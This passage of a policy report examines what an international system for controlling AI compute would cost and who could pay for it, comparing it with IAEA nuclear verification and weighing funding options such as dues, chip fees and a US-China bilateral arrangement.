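### The growing cost of watching

To keep a fixed capability from spreading, a regime has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, and each cut brings in more sites. If halving the threshold doubles the number of data centers above it, a thirty-sixfold drop means thirty-six times as many sites. The IAEA spends €171.4 million a year on verification at roughly 1,300 nuclear sites, or about €130,000 each. At that price, watching 100 data centers would cost €13 million a year. Two years later, after a thirty-sixfold drop, watching 3,600 of them would cost about €475 million a year, more than the IAEA's entire regular budget.

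How fast the operating cost grows matters more than where it starts. In the first example, suppose the leader's benefit of 20 a year is a gross benefit of 21 minus an operating cost of 1. The table shows what happens if that cost grows every year and the leader gives up once it exceeds 21.

| Operating cost grows | Net benefit in each year | Total before the leader gives up | Repays a setup cost of 60? |
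|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20, 20, 20 and so on | No limit | Yes, after three years |
| Twofold a year | 20, 19, 17, 13, 5 | 74 | Yes, in the fourth year |
| Threefold a year | 20, 18, 12 | 50 | No |
| Sixfold a year | 20, 15 | 35 | No |

At the faster rates, the leader would refuse to set up the regime even if no other country ever made an advanced chip. A lower starting cost would help only a little. If the cost began at a thousandth of the benefit instead of a twenty-first, sixfold annual growth would still push it past the benefit in less than four years.

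These costs would probably grow more slowly in practice, since a small site takes less time to inspect than a large one. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for hidden data centers. When the threshold fell, a registry limited to the largest sites would leave inspectors searching for chips that had already changed hands. Registering every advanced chip when it was made would avoid that search, which gives the leader a reason to pay more at the start.

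Monitoring small sites would also threaten people's privacy, which is partly why Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any regime. A falling threshold would eventually force governments to choose between keeping that exemption and achieving the regime's purpose. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers can link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each to train one large model, so a state could cheat by splitting its training run across sites. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A lower threshold of 2.8 × 10²⁴ would cover more models.

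### What small sites still cannot do

The estimate of 900 chips is probably too low, because a small developer does not get the full benefit of new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Leading companies measure progress near their own scale, so their figures may overstate how much the same methods help a site with a few hundred chips. If a small developer got a third of the thirty-sixfold gain, it would need about 2,700 H100s instead of 900. That would give the regime some more time, but satellites would still not detect the site.

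Finding better methods takes far more compute than using them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with only a small part going to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of its research compute went to experiments. Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with few chips can follow others with little compute if they publish their methods or if it can copy from their models, but it will struggle to get ahead of them.

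Running models at scale takes chips too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The same collection shows the record data center size doubling every seven months, or more than tripling every year. A country cut off from new chips would still gain from better algorithms, but the leader would gain as much from them and also triple its compute each year.

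The two aims lead to very different estimates of T. A leader that wants a larger economy or better-equipped armed forces than its rival needs the rival to have fewer chips, and ASML's monopoly makes that likely into the early 2030s. A leader that wants to keep a few people from designing a virus must prevent them from ever running a capable enough model, and running one may take only a handful of chips once somebody has published its weights. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialized models with dangerous abilities never needed much compute.

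### The comparison with uranium

The nuclear regime has had more than half a century to recover its setup costs, largely because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and analysts think a modern weapon needs about 4. Since the 1970s, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb. If the amount had fallen as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate that compute requirements for AI have, it would have dropped to about 220 grams within two years.

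Enriching uranium did get easier. Gas centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, the method the United States relied on during the Cold War, and they fit into much smaller buildings. That is why Pakistan could enrich uranium discreetly and Iran could put a plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Inspections became harder and more expensive, but the change took decades. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, AI developers would get nearly the same improvement in a little over two years.

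A thief can copy a model's weights but not a warhead. Highly enriched uranium also has few peaceful uses, so governments can restrict it without upsetting a large industry, whereas every extra year of chip controls costs Nvidia sales.

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they have to be replaced. Plutonium made in the 1960s still works, so a country that has made enough for a bomb is hard to disarm. Chips wear out, and long before that they become too slow and power-hungry to compete with new ones. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, so a supplier that lost control of one generation can regain some of it with the next, as long as nobody else is selling.

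## Who could fund an international system of compute controls

Chips wear out and become outdated, so a few suppliers acting together could withhold new ones from any country that rejects inspection. Several researchers have designed international systems that use this leverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what the technology can do, places these designs at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and notes that they depend on tools that do not yet work well enough, such as meters inside chips. The designs describe what inspectors would check in far more detail than who would pay them.

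### What the proposals would have states do

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an agency and an export agreement modeled on the nuclear regime. The International AI Agency would write safety standards, inspect the largest data centers and help other countries use AI. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The reward for joining would be permission to buy chips at full price, so it would cost the sellers nothing. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part at the start. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was the most likely version.

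Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed a similar system in 2024 called "Chips for Peace." Member countries would regulate their own AI developers, keep dangerous AI from spreading, and share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the rules. O'Keefe treats the sharing as compensation for the burden of regulation. It would be a recurring expense, and for now it would fall mostly on the United States and its companies, because they have most of the benefits to share.

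Others want to build the controls into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a training run stayed under some limit without revealing anything else about it, or refuse to continue a run that went over. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys the processor uses to sign its reports. The chip's owner, one government or a group of governments could write the rules, depending on the setup. The British government's research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

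The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, wrote the strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and, within 120 days, require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system. Under the draft's funding clause, the council's members would pay the regular budget through assessed contributions, and the council would decide how large the budget is and how to split it.

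Jane Vaynman, who studied the superpowers' collusion on nuclear nonproliferation with Andrew Coe, proposes a different approach for AI. She and Tristan Volpe describe it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They doubt that inspectors could verify limits on AI without learning military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for instance with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They name no budget, but much of the cost would fall on the companies that build to the cartel's standards.

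Vaynman and Volpe think that neither one dominant power nor the United States and China together could run an international system of compute controls, because AI development is too widespread and has no chokepoints. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which kept producing competitive models despite American chip controls. Belfield argues nearly the opposite, noting that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The disagreement is largely about what to control, since chips, unlike finished models, have chokepoints.

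### What an inspectorate would cost

A reasonable first guess is that an AI agency would need a budget about the size of the IAEA's regular budget, which is €442 million, or roughly $500 million. The IAEA spends about €130,000 a year on verification for each nuclear site. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so if a typical monitored site held 10,000 of them, there would be about 2,000 sites. Checking them at the IAEA's cost per site would require about $300 million a year, leaving $200 million for a registry, laboratories and administration.

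Nvidia's data center customers are spending about $430 billion a year. Nvidia has about 86 percent of the market, so the world is probably buying about $500 billion of AI chips a year. The agency would cost about 0.1 percent of that, or $25 on a $25,000 chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026, and the agency would cost about 0.05 percent of that.

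MIRI's draft would need more people, because it requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present to approve any training run above 10²² operations. If each of the 2,000 sites always had one inspector from each country, the system would need 20,000 inspectors, since filling one post around the clock takes about five people. That is roughly eight times the IAEA's entire staff. At $200,000 each, the inspectors would cost $4 billion a year, which is still only 0.8 percent of chip sales.

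### Five ways to raise the money

#### One government pays

The United States could cover $500 million with about 0.01 percent of federal revenue. Congress already gives BIS almost half as much. By Olson's condition, the United States should pay even if it would get only a small share of the benefit, because the cost is so low. It could also stop paying in any year, as it did with many of the 66 bodies it left in January 2026.

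In return, Washington would choose the director, the targets and the equipment, which is the main drawback for other countries. Beijing is very unlikely to let inspectors paid by the United States into its data centers. Other governments might distrust hardware that Americans designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the suspicion that the National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each make one of two processors that check each other's output, so neither has to trust the other's work. A single payer could run a system for its allies and for small countries that want chips, but its main rival would probably stay out.

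#### Members pay dues

If an AI agency used the IAEA's scale, the United States would pay $125 million, China $96 million and the smallest contributors $5,000 each. Under a scale based on AI compute instead of national income, the United States would pay about $360 million and China about $50 million, so the two governments would have reason to disagree over which scale to use. The UN's rates also leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but is not a UN member. MIRI's draft suggests copying the three-way agreement with the United States through which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's reactors.

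Any member can stop paying its dues, and the IAEA's arrears show that a slow penalty does little to prevent this. An agency that certifies which countries may import advanced chips could penalize nonpayment faster, by refusing to certify a country that is behind on its dues. Few governments would risk their chip supply to save a few million dollars. The threat would do little to deter the United States, however, which supplies the chips and would be the largest payer.

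Dues buy each member a vote. Large payers get their influence mainly by refusing to let the budget grow.

#### A fee on chips

Chip companies could pay instead. A fee of 0.1 percent of data center sales would cost Nvidia about $430 million a year. With chips this scarce, Nvidia probably already charges about as much as it wants to, so most of the fee would come out of its profit. The fee would be easy to collect. Belfield notes that a chip registry could start with reports from six companies, and the same registry could be used to bill them. If the fee were due when a chip left the factory, it would also cover chips that were later smuggled.

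Something similar already exists for oil spills. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds compensate people harmed by tanker spills. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay the funds directly, and governments only report how much each company received. A company that refuses to pay breaks the law. A government that wants to stop the money has to change the law or leave the treaty, either of which is more conspicuous than postponing a payment. The companies get no vote, although they would surely lobby over the rate.

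Income from a fee on chip sales would shrink as the regime succeeded, as it did when the chemical weapons inspectorate charged countries with stockpiles. If a treaty cut chip sales in half, the fee would have to double to raise the same amount. An endowment like the one Findlay proposed for the IAEA would avoid this problem. At a 4 percent return, $12.5 billion would fund the agency indefinitely, and a one-time fee of 2.5 percent on a year's chip sales would raise that amount. The US government has already set a 25 percent fee on Nvidia's H200 sales to China. The fee on one quarter's licensed sales in 2026 would have covered the agency's budget for a year. But that money came from selling an exemption to the controls, which is a poor way to fund their enforcement.

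#### Companies bear the cost directly

Governments can also order companies to do the work at their own expense. That work would be by far the most expensive part of the hardware proposals. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the security hardware might add 5 percent to a chip's cost, or 10 percent if each bloc insists on its own processor. If "cost" means Nvidia's manufacturing cost, which is about a quarter of the price, the industry-wide total would be $6 billion to $12 billion a year. If it means the price buyers pay, the total would be $25 billion to $50 billion a year.

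Some of this spending would happen anyway. Petrie and colleagues point out that customers already want chips that encrypt their data and models, and that Nvidia and Amazon have been adding such features. Commercial designs still cut corners on security because chipmakers are rushing to stay ahead of competitors. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design reviewed by experts from several countries. They note that such projects have little money, but that governments and philanthropists could easily provide more. Any company whose design became the standard would have an advantage, so companies would fight hard over the details.

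A company cannot lawfully stop paying for compliance, but it can lobby its government to relax the rule. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would often accept the burden. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, where American chemical companies could have lost up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets. This argument is stronger once a regime exists, because until then a company loses nothing by staying outside. Nvidia has lobbied against much lighter rules than these.

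Governments might also owe chip owners compensation. MIRI's draft would let private owners keep their chips but require them to move smaller clusters into monitored buildings. If the American government took chips outright, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes 3.4 million H100-equivalents to smaller firms and unknown owners, and buying a tenth of those at that price would cost more than $10 billion.

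#### Washington and Beijing pay together

Under MIRI's draft, a k-group of two, the United States and China, would pay the whole cost. If they divided $500 million in proportion to their UN assessment rates, the United States would pay $262 million and China $238 million. If they divided it by their shares of AI compute, the United States would pay $439 million and China $61 million.

Either government could stop the system by withholding its money or by vetoing the budget, since the council acts only by consensus. Both have been paying their IAEA dues late. In an agency with two payers, though, a missed payment would be obvious at once, and the other government could respond the same week by closing its own data centers to inspectors. The IAEA's penalty, loss of voting rights, comes only after two years.

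The two countries paying for the system would control nearly everything, including the director, surprise inspections and limits on training. Other countries would pay no dues and have no vote. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty worked on similar terms for a long time, but it promised the other members reactors and eventual disarmament.

### Sharing AI as an inducement

Belfield's agency would inspect its members and help them use AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Suppose access to the best AI models is worth 5 to a country, and it loses 3 by accepting inspections and limits. It will join if membership is the only way to get access. But if it can download a free model worth 4, membership adds only 1, and it will stay out. The best open-weight models are about three months behind, so many countries are probably in this position. The agency would need to offer something they cannot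 download, such as the chips or computing time to run models on a large scale.

The cheapest version is a promise to keep selling, which costs the leader nothing if it would have sold anyway, much as the nuclear treaty promised peaceful technology that Washington was already providing. Giving access away costs far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Providing 50 countries with 10 megawatts each would use capacity that could otherwise earn close to $12 billion a year, or 24 times the agency's budget. If data centers had spare capacity, the cost would be mostly electricity, which is less than a tenth of revenue, but they currently have little to spare. Since the American government owns neither the models nor most of the data centers, it would have to buy this access or order companies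 to provide it.

Other countries could share the expense. Belfield describes a French government commission's proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. One percent of this year's data center spending would be almost $10 billion. A fund like the one proposed, Current AI, began in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks and donors help pay for compute in poorer countries. Such aid could do a lot of good, but it encourages nonproliferation only if countries that refuse the rules do not get it.

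#### Access that the leader can take back

The leader also has to consider how much power it gives away by sharing its AI. It can limit the risk by sharing older or more specialized models and by letting foreigners use them only over the internet, where it can watch for misuse and cut anyone off. Recipients know they could be cut off, and after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a government that had closed its own AI program in exchange for access would have good reason to worry.

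Petrie and colleagues suggest a way around this. Their hardware would let a developer place a model on chips in another country, where it would run privately and permanently in an enclosure that kept anyone from copying it or removing its safeguards. The recipient could then rely on the benefit. But the leader could no longer threaten to cut off access, and would need another way to punish a recipient that broke the rules. The hardware would also have to resist attack by a government that possesses the chips, which nobody has yet achieved.

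A small country might settle for access that Washington can revoke, but China almost certainly would not stop its own AI development in exchange for it. China would want permanent access, a vote on what the United States may build, or both, and either would reduce the lead that many American officials want to protect.

### The expensive parts of the bill

| Cost | Rough size per year | Compared with the agency |
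|---|---|---|
| An agency with the IAEA's regular budget | $500 million | 1 |
| American and Chinese inspectors always on site | $4 billion | 8 times |
| Security hardware in new AI chips | $6 billion to $50 billion | 12 to 100 times |
| Free AI access for 50 countries | $12 billion | 24 times |
| A year's delay to the data centers that big American companies are building | $37 billion or more | 74 times or more |
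| Nvidia's forgone sales in China, before resale | $60 billion to $100 billion | 120 to 200 times |

The country loses far less than $100 billion, because Nvidia sells most of those chips to other buyers, but even 1 percent of that amount, $1 billion, is twice the agency's budget.

An agency might lower this cost. If inspectors could confirm that a Chinese data center was doing nothing dangerous, Washington could let Nvidia sell to it. An extra $1 billion in profit from such sales would cover the agency's cost twice. A leader that worried only about dangerous uses of AI would find this attractive, but one that wanted to stay ahead would refuse, because even harmless data centers strengthen China's economy.

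Delays are expensive because a data center earns nothing until it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a typical 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Delaying approval of one such site for a year would cost its owner more than the agency spends. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on data centers this year. If the sites are worth at least what they cost, delaying all of them by a year would, at the same rate, cost $37 billion or more. A pause that covered every country would cost each company somewhat less, since none would lose customers to a faster competitor.

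This leaves out the military and political value of being ahead, which nobody can reliably price. MIRI's draft acknowledges that it would give up the American lead. It sets its training limit at 10²⁴ operations, so companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones at anything near today's scale.

The historical precedents are discouraging. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also note that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have accepted nothing as intrusive. MIRI's draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the leading navies scrapped dozens of large warships. But those navies had substitutes, because they kept many battleships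 and went on to build aircraft carriers and cruisers, while a country that stopped training better AI models might have no substitute.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a nonproliferation regime with rules on use is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. The leading power would have to pay for inspectors and some inducements and give up some sales, as the United States has done in the nuclear case.

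### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he did not describe any. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that the Chinese account emphasized keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

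The result goes a little beyond the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government has committed money to it. An incident channel needs only a few officials and a secure line on each side, so it is weak evidence of what either government would pay for inspections.

The United States and China are far apart on the role of international bodies in AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by such bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI, and he repeated this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. China wants a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted it that autumn.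 The Chinese government has presented it mainly as a way to share AI and coordinate rules, which would appeal to the countries that American chip controls leave out. China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

A plan that relies on dues to a large agency therefore has little chance with the current American administration. A bilateral arrangement would conflict less with what Kratsios said. Under their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's bases without an international agency. Washington and Beijing could do the same for data centers. Each would pay its own inspectors, probably from a defense or intelligence budget, so there would be no dues to fall behind on. But this would start with inspections of the two leading countries, and great powers have found inspections of themselves hardest to accept. Somebody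 would also still have to pay to inspect everyone else.
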